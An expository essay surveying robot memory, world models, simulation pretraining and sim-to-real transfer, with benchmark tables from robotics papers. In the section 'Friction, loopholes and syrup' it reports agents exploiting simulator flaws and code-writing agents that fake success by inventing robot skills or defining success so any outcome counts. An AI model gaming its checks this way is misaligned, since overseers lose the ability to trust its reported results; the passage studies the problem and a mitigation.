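Two of the robots, Tom and Jerry, were toy cars. Each had four infrared sensors that detected only whether something was near, and its whole program fitted on a chip with 256 logic gates. One layer of the program steered the car towards moving objects, while another stopped it from hitting them. Together the layers made the car chase things at a slight distance, although no part of the program contained a plan to do so.

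A larger robot, Herbert, collected empty drinks cans. One part of its program drove it up to a can, and another part made the arm reach when it detected that the wheels had stopped. The first part sent no message to the second, so the robot's position and stillness replaced an internal signal.

Brooks's robots had some memory. Their programs used timers and stored values, and a robot called Allen measured how far it had travelled so that it could keep heading for a distant place. *Intelligence without Representation*, a 2020 look back at Brooks's work, quotes his later remark that critics often attacked an earlier paper for advocating no representation at all. His slogan is most convincing about the present, because a robot can't observe how things used to be unless something left a trace, and it can't observe what would happen if it acted differently.

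### Learning to leave notes

A designer wrote the chalk rules, but a system can also learn such rules. In *Learning Policies with External Memory* (1999), Peshkin, Meuleau and Kaelbling used a simulated cart on a line of five locations. The cart had to drive back and forth between an unloading place at one end and a loading place at the other, but it could not sense whether it was loaded. The three locations in between looked the same in both directions, so the cart could not reliably choose the right direction using a fixed rule based on its view alone.

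The researchers added one bit of external memory. The cart could see the bit at every step and could spend a step setting or clearing it. A good policy sets the bit at the unloading place, drives right while the bit is set, clears it at the loading place and drives left. The cart had to discover such a policy by trial and error, with a reward only after a completed trip.

Peshkin and colleagues compared two learning methods over 50 runs of 1,000 trips each. With either method, most runs settled on the shortest possible trip, which takes nine steps: eight to cover the distance and one, presumably, to change the bit. A few runs found this solution but later lost it. In a harder version, the cart received a penalty if it loaded at the wrong one of two places. Only one method worked in this version, because the other treated every step of a failed trip as equally responsible.

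The experiment shows that a controller with no memory of its own can learn what to write to an external bit and when. But the bit was always visible, and only the controller could change it. Such a bit is equivalent to a single recurrent neuron, and it counts as external only because of where the designer drew the agent's boundary.

Most real marks stay in one place, and an agent sees them only when it comes back. Martin, Mince and colleagues (2026) studied such marks in *Artifacts as Memory Beyond the Agent Boundary*. They define an artifact as an observation which guarantees that a particular other observation came earlier, as a folded page guarantees that the reader once saw it unfolded. They prove that any history containing an artifact has at least one observation that can be removed without losing information about what the agent will observe next.

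They then had simulated agents search for a goal in a grid of 13 by 13 squares. Without marks on the grid, the simplest agents needed at least 256 weights per action to reach it. When the shortest path was visible, smaller agents reached it reliably too. But the researchers had drawn that path, so it wasn't a record of where the agent had been. In a better test, the agent's own steps left a trail that slowly faded. The trail increased the total reward for agents of nearly every size, but only those with 256 weights per action clearly matched larger ones that had no trail. The saving was in weights, which store what an agent has learned over many trips, rather than in a record of the current trip.

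### Acting on old information

A loop through the world is slow. Writing a digit by hand takes perhaps half a second, long enough for the visual system to go through 30 to 50 successive stages of processing. This is less of a problem for software, because a program can write and reread a token much faster than a person can write a word.

Sensory delay is the larger problem for a moving body. The fastest reflexes in the arm take about 25 to 50 milliseconds, and corrections based on sight take roughly 100 to 200. If a hand moves at 50 centimetres a second and the visual information is 150 milliseconds old, the hand is 7.5 centimetres beyond where it appears to be. A controller that stopped the hand only after seeing it reach a cup would knock the cup over.

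Brains seem to compensate with forward models, which predict the result of a movement from a copy of the command that caused it. If the senses are d steps behind, a forward model M estimates the present state as

ŝ(t) = M(… M(M(s(t−d), a(t−d)), a(t−d+1)) …, a(t−1)).

A forward model starts from the last state the senses reported and applies every command issued since. In the example of the hand, it would add 0.15 × 50 = 7.5 centimetres. The eyes are a more extreme case, since they often finish a jump from one point to another within 50 milliseconds, before sight can correct it. Many neuroscientists think that the cerebellum, at the back of the brain, contains forward models, partly because people with damage there tend to overshoot when they reach for something.

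A forward model needs a record of recent commands, and the agent must store that record internally because sensory feedback from the world arrives too late to supply it. This storage does not require a loop. The delay is short and fairly constant, so a feedforward network could make the prediction if its input included the last few commands.

### Robots with and without memory

Much of the world is also out of sight. Many current robots run vision-language-action models, which turn camera images and a written instruction into movements. Many of these models use only the current view. As Dai, Fu and colleagues explain in *RoboMME* (2026), the current view was enough for most earlier tests because the scene showed what to do next. A half-laid table, for example, shows which plates are missing. Brooks's claim holds well for such tasks.

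In 2026, several teams built tests in which the same view can require different actions, depending on what happened before. The sixteen tabletop tasks in RoboMME include moving a cube a set number of times and finding a cube under one of several containers that have swapped places. Chen, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *RMBench*, measure a task's demands by the smallest number of past observations that a policy needs in order to act optimally. Volovikov, Nurtayev and colleagues (2026), in *MIKASA-Robo-MMM*, tested a robot that drives around a simulated kitchen. All three teams used π0.5, a model from the company Physical Intelligence, as the policy without memory. The table gives the percentage of successful attempts:

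| Test | Without memory | With memory |
|---|---|---|
| RoboMME, 16 simulated tasks | 17.9 | 44.5 |
| RoboMME, 4 tasks on a real robot | 10.0 | 62.5 |
| RMBench, 9 simulated tasks | 10.4 | 42.0 |
| RMBench, 3 tasks on a real robot | 5.8 | 22.5 |
| MIKASA-Robo-MMM, 6 simulated tasks | 1.8 | 10.7 |

People scored 90.5% on the simulated RoboMME tasks, but they only had to choose each next step, and a program carried it out perfectly.

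Only the RoboMME figures compare versions of the same model. The best policy on RMBench differed from π0.5 in design and learned from extra labels marking the stages of a task, and the best policy in the kitchen was built on another model. Chen and colleagues also ran a cleaner test by removing parts of their own policy. On tasks that depend on a single earlier view, removing the component that stored the first view cut the success rate from 52.8% to 26.8%. But in a task that involved covering and uncovering blocks, removing it raised the success rate from 68% to 92%, because another component already held the relevant history and the old view interfered.

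*Streaming Visual Memory for Generative World-Action Models* (2026) notes in its review of earlier work that memory is useful only if training teaches the policy to use it. In one kitchen task, the robot had to close an open drawer, put an apple on a plate and reopen the same drawer. The best policy usually went for the bottom drawer, regardless of which one had been open. Every policy failed all 100 attempts. Choosing at random among the four drawers would be right a quarter of the time, so driving and grasping must have been part of the problem.

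The kitchen's designers had to stop the robot from using its surroundings as memory. The simulator fully shuts any drawer less than 5 millimetres open, since a small gap would show which one the robot had used. When the robot searches cupboards, it must return to a rug after each one, so its position cannot show how far it has got. In an ordinary kitchen, a robot could leave the drawer slightly open as a reminder, like the agent with the chalk. The tests therefore show how badly a policy without memory does when its surroundings contain no record of what it has done, which is not always the case in a home.

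They also show a need for memory rather than for internal loops. The best policy in the RoboMME paper stored a sample of earlier camera images and looked back at them, much as a transformer looks back at text. The best version with a recurrent state reached only 22.4%. Dai and colleagues think it scored low because they had added shallow recurrent layers to a model trained without them, which made training unstable. In *Dual-Stream Memory for Vision-Language-Action Policies*, Wang, Liu and colleagues (2026) later combined a recurrent state with retrieval of stored images and reached 49.2% on the same tasks. The recurrence, the retrieval or both may have contributed to that gain.

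### Jobs that have to stay inside

Some thinking involves no action. Jean-Dominique Bauby, who had locked-in syndrome, composed and memorized each passage of his memoir in his head before dictating it. He could not record anything until his assistant arrived. Planning also has to come before action when mistakes have serious consequences. A climber, for example, needs to judge whether a ledge will hold before stepping onto it.

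Acting in the world and sensing the results can replace internal loops for long-term storage and long calculations if the agent has somewhere to write, has enough time, and can see what it wrote when it needs it. This can also coordinate parts of a system that exchange no signals, as in the robot Herbert. It cannot correct a movement that ends before sensory feedback arrives, recover hidden information that nobody recorded, or compare plans that the agent has not tried. Those tasks need memory or prediction inside the agent, which might come from stored images, lists of recent commands or extra network layers instead of recurrent neurons.

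## Whether training in simulation can replace experience of the real world

A climber relies on years of experience with rock to judge a ledge before stepping onto it. A machine might get similar experience from simulation pretraining, which means practising in an artificial environment before acting in the real one. Falls in simulation do no physical damage, and thousands of copies of the machine can practise at once. If the skills carry over, a robot could have decades of simulated practice before it first acts in the physical world.

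### Written rules and learned predictions

A physics simulator follows rules that people wrote. It stores the position x, velocity v and mass m of every object and moves time forward in small steps Δt:

v ← v + (F/m) · Δt, and then x ← x + v · Δt,

where F is the total force on the object. The force on a ball in flight is easy to calculate. When a hand grips a cup, the simulator also has to work out where the surfaces touch, how hard they press and whether they slide. In ABC News' *All the world's a robot-staging ground for tech entrepreneurs building 'physical AI'* (2026), the roboticist Martin Hebert names this contact as one reason why picking up a mug is much more complex than predicting the next word.

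To train a policy in a physics simulator, a program repeats five steps:

1. It places a simulated robot in a starting position.
2. The policy receives simulated sensor readings and chooses an action.
3. The simulator calculates the forces and moves everything forward.
4. The program gives a reward, for instance for turning a cube closer to a target.
5. After many such steps, training adjusts the weights to make well-rewarded actions more likely.

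Developers then copy the weights to a real robot.

A learned world model replaces a simulator's written rules with a network that learns from recordings, usually video, to predict how a scene will change. The policy then practises on those predictions. Nobody has to write down how cloth folds, but the predictions depend on what the recordings contain.

The term "world model" also covers systems with other purposes. Fei-Fei Li, the founder of World Labs, wrote in June 2026 that it was among the most overloaded terms in AI, ABC News reports. A model that can draw a garden from a new angle may not predict what happens when a robot pulls up a plant, as a world model in LeCun's sense would.

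### A thousand hands with different friction

A policy trained in one simulator may depend on that simulator's exact settings. Suppose a robot pushes a block and lets go when it is moving at 1 metre per second. The block slides v²/(2μg), where μ is the coefficient of friction and g is the acceleration due to gravity. With μ = 0.5 in the simulator, the block stops after 10 centimetres. If the real table has μ = 0.3, it stops after 17 centimetres, so the robot overshoots every time.

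Domain randomisation deals with differences between the simulator and the real world by training one policy π in many versions of the simulator, for example with different values of friction μ. If R(π, μ) is the reward the policy earns when friction is μ, the policy is trained to maximise the average of R(π, μ) over a wide range of μ.

Take a simulated hand that holds a 100-gram cube between two fingertips. Friction at both fingertips has to support the cube's weight, so each finger must press with a force of at least mg/(2μ):

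| Friction coefficient | Smallest force that holds the cube | Result of pressing with 1 newton |
|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | 1.96 newtons | The cube slips |
| 0.5 | 0.98 newtons | The cube barely holds |
| 1.0 | 0.49 newtons | The cube holds easily |

The program gives each of several thousand hands a different friction value, keeps that value fixed during an attempt, and does not include it in the policy's input. Always pressing with 2 newtons would hold every cube in the table, but to turn a cube in the hand, the fingers must also let it slide at the right moment, and a grip that suits a slippery cube would jam a rough one. A policy with some memory can do better by adjusting its grip. If the cube slips at 1 newton, friction must be below about 0.49, and the fingers can press harder from then on. This earns more reward across the whole range of friction values, so training tends to produce policies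 that do it.

The weights of such a policy contain a method for estimating friction, and its activations contain the current estimate, so the weights can stay fixed when the robot handles a real cube. The ability to adapt, learned during training, thus replaces learning after deployment, at least for the properties that developers varied in simulation.

### From a robot hand to new rules

OpenAI tested this in 2018 with a robot hand that had to turn a cube to a series of target positions. The policy practised only in simulation, for the equivalent of about a hundred years, which took some 50 hours. The simulations varied friction, sizes, weights, motor strength and other properties. The researchers then counted how many targets the real hand reached before it dropped the cube or got stuck:

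| Policy | Median number of targets reached |
|---|---|
| Varied simulations, recurrent network | 13 |
| Varied simulations, feedforward network | 3.5 |
| Unvaried simulation, recurrent network | 0 |

Training produced a useful skill only when the simulation was varied, and adding memory improved the skill considerably. After the recurrent network had handled a simulated cube for five seconds, whether the cube was larger or smaller than average could be predicted from the network's activations in 80% of cases. The result is stronger evidence for the value of memory than for the value of recurrent loops, because the feedforward network was not given past observations.

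A year later, the hand turned the faces of a Rubik's Cube while a conventional program worked out the moves. It completed 60% of scrambles that needed 15 face rotations and 20% of those that needed 26. This time the training program automatically widened the range of conditions whenever the policy performed well. The hand kept working when the researchers put a rubber glove on it or prodded it with a toy giraffe, neither of which had appeared in training. Varied training can therefore prepare a policy for some conditions it has not encountered before.

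Google DeepMind's adaptive agent, from 2023, extended the idea from physical properties to the rules of a task. In its simulated world, objects could change or disappear when they touched, under rules that differed between tasks. During training, the agent attempted each task several times and had to work out hidden rules by experimenting. Training favoured tasks slightly beyond its current ability. The agent's weights were then fixed, but it could still discover the rules of new tasks and improve within a few attempts, about as fast as people did. All the new tasks came from the same simulated universe, so the experiment did not test whether the agent could adapt to a kind of rule that its designers had left out.

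### Sixty-two hours with a robot arm

Video supplies much more experience than robots do, but it rarely records the forces and commands behind a movement. In *V-JEPA 2* (2025), Assran, Bardes, LeCun and colleagues, mainly at Meta, tried to train a world model mostly on video, using robot data only to teach it the effects of actions.

A network was first trained on more than a million hours of internet video. The training program hid parts of each clip, and the network had to predict vectors representing the missing parts. Because it did not have to predict every pixel, it could learn the path of a moving object and ignore the position of each blade of grass.

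They then froze this network and trained a second one, with 300 million weights, on less than 62 hours of recordings of people operating a robot arm by remote control. The second network learned to use the current view, the arm's position and an action to predict the vectors for the next view. The recordings were not labelled with the task or whether it succeeded.

To act, the robot needs a picture of the goal. If z is the vector representation of the current view, s the arm's position and P the predictor, the program looks for the action a that minimises

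|P(a; s, z) − z(goal)|.

The robot tries 800 candidate movements in the model, keeps the most promising, draws new candidates near them and repeats this ten times. It then makes the chosen movement, takes another picture and starts again. Each movement takes 16 seconds to plan.

Assran and colleagues tested the system on arms in two laboratories that did not appear in the training data. They compared it with Octo, a model that learns by imitating recorded robot movements. The table gives the percentage of 20 attempts that succeeded:

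| Task | Octo | V-JEPA 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Reach a position | 100 | 100 |
| Grasp a cup | 15 | 65 |
| Grasp a box | 0 | 25 |
| Pick up a cup and place it | 15 | 80 |
| Pick up a box and place it | 10 | 65 |

Sixty-two hours is very little for a skill that carries over to new rooms. But the researchers had to supply pictures of the intermediate stages for the last two tasks, and they tried several camera positions before finding one that worked. Prediction errors also build up over longer plans. The box results are odd, since placing a box includes grasping it, and suggest that 20 attempts give only a rough estimate.

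### Diamonds in Minecraft

The Dreamer systems train inside a learned model of their environment. Their best-known test is to find a diamond in the game Minecraft, which takes an experienced player about 20 minutes. *Mastering Diverse Domains through World Models* (2023) describes an earlier version, DreamerV3, which found diamonds without human examples but needed up to 100 million steps in the game itself, or about 58 days of play at 20 steps a second.

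Dreamer 4, which *Training Agents Inside of Scalable World Models* (2025) introduced, never played the game during training. It learned in three stages:

1. A network with 2 billion weights learned from recordings of human play to predict the next frame from earlier frames and the player's actions.
2. The system learned to imitate the players and to predict rewards.
3. The policy practised inside the predicted game by trial and error.

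Dreamer 4 learned from about 2,500 hours of recordings, a hundredth of what OpenAI's earlier VPT agent had used, and did substantially better. Practice inside the model also worked better than imitation alone. With action labels for only 100 hours of the video, the model's predictions reached 85% of the score of a model trained with labels for all of it on one measure of image accuracy, and matched it on another.

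Diamonds turned up in only 0.7% of hour-long attempts, and the model worked from just 192 frames at a time, less than ten seconds of play. Its skills carried over from a learned copy of Minecraft to the original, but the original is itself a computer program with simple physics, so the gap was much smaller than the one between a simulated hand and a real one.

### Genie and its critics

Google DeepMind (2024) presented Genie 2 as a source of endless environments for training and testing agents. Genie 2 turned a single picture into a world that a person or an AI agent could explore with a keyboard and mouse. Genie 3 followed in 2025 and responded in real time. Google tested it with SIMA, an agent that follows instructions in games. According to TechRepublic's *Google's Genie 3 Simulates 3D Worlds for AI Training*, Genie 3 received the agent's actions but not its goal, so it could not simply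 generate the outcome the agent was meant to reach. The Decoder's *Google Deepmind's Genie 3 generates interactive 3D worlds that stay consistent* lists its main limits as few possible actions, sessions of only a few minutes, and unreliable results with several agents. The public version stopped after 60 seconds, as *Google opens up its video-game world builder* notes.

Google released a research preview of Genie 4 on 27 October 2026. *Genie 4* (Hadsell, Rivas and Qi, 2026) announces sound, better physics and more natural human movement. *Google Releases New-Generation World Model Genie 4* (Yu Yan, 2026, in Chinese) reports that scenes stay consistent for about two minutes, twice as long as in Genie 3. In one demonstration, the language model Gemini 4 Argon broke an instruction into steps, and Genie 4 generated video of a humanoid robot carrying them out in a game of checkers. Google expects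 more such "hybrid world models", in which a language model supplies code and text while Genie simulates the scene.

No robot moved in that demonstration, and *Google's Genie 4 creates worlds you can walk through* (Popular AI, 2026) objects that the demonstrations don't show whether a robot trained in these worlds would do as well outside them. It adds that the launch examples include no repeatable comparison with physical measurements. The model can show a watermelon bursting convincingly in one clip and still get mass and force wrong in many others.

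Viewers of the launch videos noticed a castle tower that changed from square to round, and a motorcyclist who acquired a helmet although the prompt specified none. These are scattered observations, but Google acknowledges that objects and details can drift. A robot that practised in such a world might learn that a cup behind a box may be gone when it looks again. Popular AI fairly adds that the errors do not prove Genie 4 lacks an internal representation of space.

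Google called the ability to explore unlimited realistic environments "a key stepping stone on the path to AGI". TechRadar's *Google says its new Genie 4 model is a 'key stepping stone'* is sceptical of this claim because creating a convincing fake world is not the same as understanding the real one. For training, understanding matters less than whether the simulation's errors affect the skill being taught. A simulation that wrongly makes towers unstable might still teach a robot to follow a path, but probably not to stack plates.

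### Language models that program robots

By late 2026, some of the most interesting robot systems used no learned world model. Instead, a language model wrote the robot's program, often testing it in a physics simulator before the robot ran it. *AGRO-SUVIDE* (2026), which applies this approach to surgery, traces it to Code as Policies, a 2022 method in which a model wrote code to combine existing robot skills.

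*GaP* (Chen, Xie and colleagues, 2026) organises a robot's program as a graph. Each node does one job, such as finding an object in a picture or planning a grasp, and the connections determine what happens next. Several AI agents build the graph from a library of 51 skills, run it on many simulated versions of the task, find the step that fails and revise it. The finished program then runs on the robot without the agents. *Flip Anything with Agentic Robotics Self-Learning* (2026) used the same system, with Claude Fable 5.1 as the programmer, to refine a program for turning over 24 differently shaped objects.

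GaP is meant for places like warehouses and commercial kitchens where, unlike in a home, the object shapes, work area and range of positions are known in advance. Its simulator starts from this information, so Chen and colleagues do not need domain randomisation.

Agents can also build the simulator. *I changed my mind about world models* (Lorica, 2026) describes a test in which the roboticist Ken Goldberg gave a language model a physics engine and a short video of a robot wiping ink off a metal bar. The model built a simulation, agents used it to improve the robot's program, and the real robot ran the improved program. In one trial, the robot pushed the bar over because nobody could reliably tell the bar's mass from the video. *Gemini 4 Argon for Robotics* (Rao, 2026) gives a similar example from Google. Before a four-legged Spot robot threw away a drinks can, Argon built a simulated copy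 of the pedal bin and practised balancing on three legs while the fourth pressed the pedal.

A language model can operate a physical robot directly without first practicing the task in simulation, as in *Agent as Policy for Robotic Manipulation* (2026). The drawback is that the model has to keep running, whereas a program refined in simulation can run again without further use of the model.

Even in a simulator with no unknown physics, writing a program entirely in advance was no substitute for observing results during the task. *Make Code as Policy Great Again* (2026) compared the two approaches on five simulated tasks, using the same set of robot tools. Agents that looked at the result of each step before choosing the next succeeded in 56% of attempts, compared with 24% for programs written beforehand. Success averaged 53% with the tools and 18% when the agents controlled the robot's fingertips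 directly.

### What robots can do in late 2026

The largest comparison of these agents so far is a test with 1,156 tasks and 47 kinds of simulated robot. Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Embodied First Exam*, ran eight agents on 456 of the harder tasks, which range from untying knots to playing football. In the standard setting, an agent gets only the robot's sensor readings and usually cannot start again after a mistake. In the privileged setting, it can read the exact state of the simulation and restart as often as it likes. In the real-time setting, the simulation keeps running while the agent thinks. The table gives success rates in per cent for the four best agents:

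| Model | Standard (456 tests) | Privileged (391 tests) | Real time (54 tests) |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | 33.6 | 77.5 | 31.5 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 25.0 | 59.3 | 7.4 |
| Gemini 4 Argon | 24.1 | 42.7 | 9.3 |
| Kimi 3.1 Pro | 10.1 | 37.6 | 7.4 |

On the 391 tasks that have both versions, GPT-6 Astra solved 30% in the standard setting and 77% in the privileged one. The difference roughly measures how much a perfect simulator would help, since an agent with an exact copy of its surroundings could practise there until something worked. Being able to start again helped GPT-6 Astra more than knowing exactly where everything was. In the football task, the only agents that won had used simulation to train a separate policy.

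These figures understate general ability because Wang and colleagues left out tasks they considered easy and most tasks that a smaller model had solved. The figures may also overstate what the agents could do with real robots, because even the standard setting uses simulated physics.

Evidence from working robots is patchier. Ambi Robotics, whose machines sort packages, had agents analyse 500 events from its warehouses, and in about ten hours the agents developed three possible improvements. To find out which ones worked, the company had to try all three on real robots, which it did for ten days. Lorica reports that two made the robots slower and the third raised output by 4.2 packages an hour. Ambi then installed the third on 30% of its American fleet.

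AI Magazine's *Humanoids Get Smarter* (2026) reports that Google's Gemini Robotics 2 can control an entire humanoid robot. Like the Spot demonstration, this shows a capability without measuring how often the robot succeeds.

Homes are harder than laboratories because every kitchen has different objects, drawers and lighting. The developers of π0.5, the policy that later did badly on tests of memory, reported in 2025 that it could tidy kitchens and bedrooms it had never seen, though not always at the first try. They relied on real data rather than simulation: about 400 hours from mobile robots in roughly a hundred homes, plus recordings from other robots and material from the web. Later that year, the company Generalist said it had trained its GEN-0 model on 270,000 hours of real manipulation. Compared with those figures, simulation and video save a great deal of robot time, but they have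 so far produced narrower skills:

| System | Data that includes actions | What carried over |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's hand, 2018 | None for the policy, some measurements to set up the simulator | Turning a cube in a real hand |
| V-JEPA 2 | Under 62 hours with a robot arm | Handling cups and boxes in two new laboratories |
| Dreamer 4 | About 2,500 hours of game recordings | Play in the original game |
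| Genie 3 and 4 | Undisclosed | Nothing yet established for real robots |
| π0.5 | About 400 hours in homes, plus other robot data | Tidying in unfamiliar homes |

### Friction, loopholes and syrup

Researchers call the loss of performance when a system moves from a simulator to the real world the sim-to-real gap. It is smallest where the physics is simple. In 2023, a racing drone that had practised mainly in simulation beat three human champions, after its developers had used some recorded flights to correct the simulator. A robot hand is harder to simulate because, unlike a drone in flight, it constantly touches objects. Lorica notes that small errors in friction, weight, stiffness or contact can make a policy that worked in simulation fail on a real robot.

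Trial and error makes these errors worse, because it seeks out whatever earns a reward, including mistakes in the simulator. In OpenAI's 2019 game of hide-and-seek, simulated agents learned to stand on a box and ride it across the floor, which the physics allowed although nobody had intended it. The same can happen in a learned model. In 2018, David Ha and Jürgen Schmidhuber trained an agent inside a model of a video game in which monsters throw fireballs. They could make the model's predictions more or less random, and they compared how many time steps the agent survived in the model and in the game:

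| Randomness of the predictions | Survival in the model | Survival in the real game |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 2,086 | 193 |
| 1.0 | 1,145 | 868 |
| 1.15 | 918 | 1,092 |
| 1.3 | 732 | 753 |

With little randomness, the agent found ways of moving that kept the model's monsters from firing. It scored very well in the model but did no better in the game than an agent that moved at random, which scored 210. More randomness made such loopholes unreliable, so the agent had to learn to dodge. Domain randomisation works for a similar reason, since a trick that depends on one exact friction value fails in most of the other simulations. Too much randomness made the task needlessly hard, as the last row shows.

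Chen and colleagues report another kind of loophole, in which agents that write code sometimes "solve" a task by inventing skills the robot does not have or by defining success so that any outcome counts. To reduce the incentive to do this, GaP separates writing a program from testing it.

A harder problem arises when the real world differs from the simulations in a way the designers never varied. Suppose someone has spilled syrup on the cube. In the simulations, friction disappears when the fingers stop pressing, whatever the value of μ, but syrup keeps the cube stuck to them. A policy that estimates only μ might treat the cube as very rough and open the fingers to release it, and the cube would stay attached. A better estimate of μ would not help, because no value of μ produces this behavior. The robot would have to detect that the whole range of explanations it was considering was wrong.

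Designers can add stickiness to the next simulator, and then whatever causes the next failure. If the world is too big to learn in advance, as the big world hypothesis holds, they will never finish. But a policy can cope with some surprises without having the correct explanation for them. OpenAI's robot hand coped with the rubber glove, presumably because the glove's effects resembled some mixture of conditions the policy had practised. How much varied training helps depends on how many real surprises resemble something in training, which has to be found by experiment rather than inferred from the size of the world.

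### Whose experience it is

Fellous and colleagues count a simulated hand as a body, but Ma and Narayanan do not. Under either definition, a policy with no physical experience turned a real cube in 2018. For that skill, the loop of sensing and acting was enough during learning, and a physical body was needed only to perform it.

These systems still learned from the physical world indirectly. People had worked out the laws of motion by experiment, and OpenAI's engineers had measured the real hand to set up their simulator. V-JEPA 2 learned from videos that people had filmed and from a robot arm that people had steered. Like language models trained on text, these systems could skip the experience because people had already had it. A simulator can therefore replace a robot's own practice, but it cannot include facts about the world that nobody has measured, written down or filmed.

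The mass of the metal bar in Goldberg's test is an example of such a missing fact. More video of a robot wiping the bar might never have revealed its mass, while one gentle push would have. Engineers have long known how to estimate mass from a push, so fixing this failure requires a measurement, not a new theory of intelligence. GPT-6 Astra's results support the same conclusion, since the model could solve many more tasks when restarts let it try things out.

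Other results suggest that method matters as well as data. Assran and colleagues also adapted Cosmos, a model that predicts whole video images and was trained on 20 million hours of video. In one of the two laboratories, Cosmos never placed the cup or the box, while V-JEPA 2 placed the cup in 80% of attempts and the box in 50%. Part of Cosmos's disadvantage was speed, since it took four minutes to plan each movement even with a tenth as many candidate movements to consider. Still, V-JEPA 2 did better after training on far less video, which gives some support to LeCun's view that a system should predict what matters in a scene and ignore the rest.

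The syrup problem is the best candidate for a missing principle. People who touch a sticky cube usually notice the surprise at once and try something else. The adaptive agent did the same when the rules were of a familiar kind. If more varied training also makes agents better at handling surprises that no designer included, then they mostly lacked data. If they improve only on the kinds of surprise they have practised, they will need a way to form new explanations after deployment, which a simulator cannot do for them.
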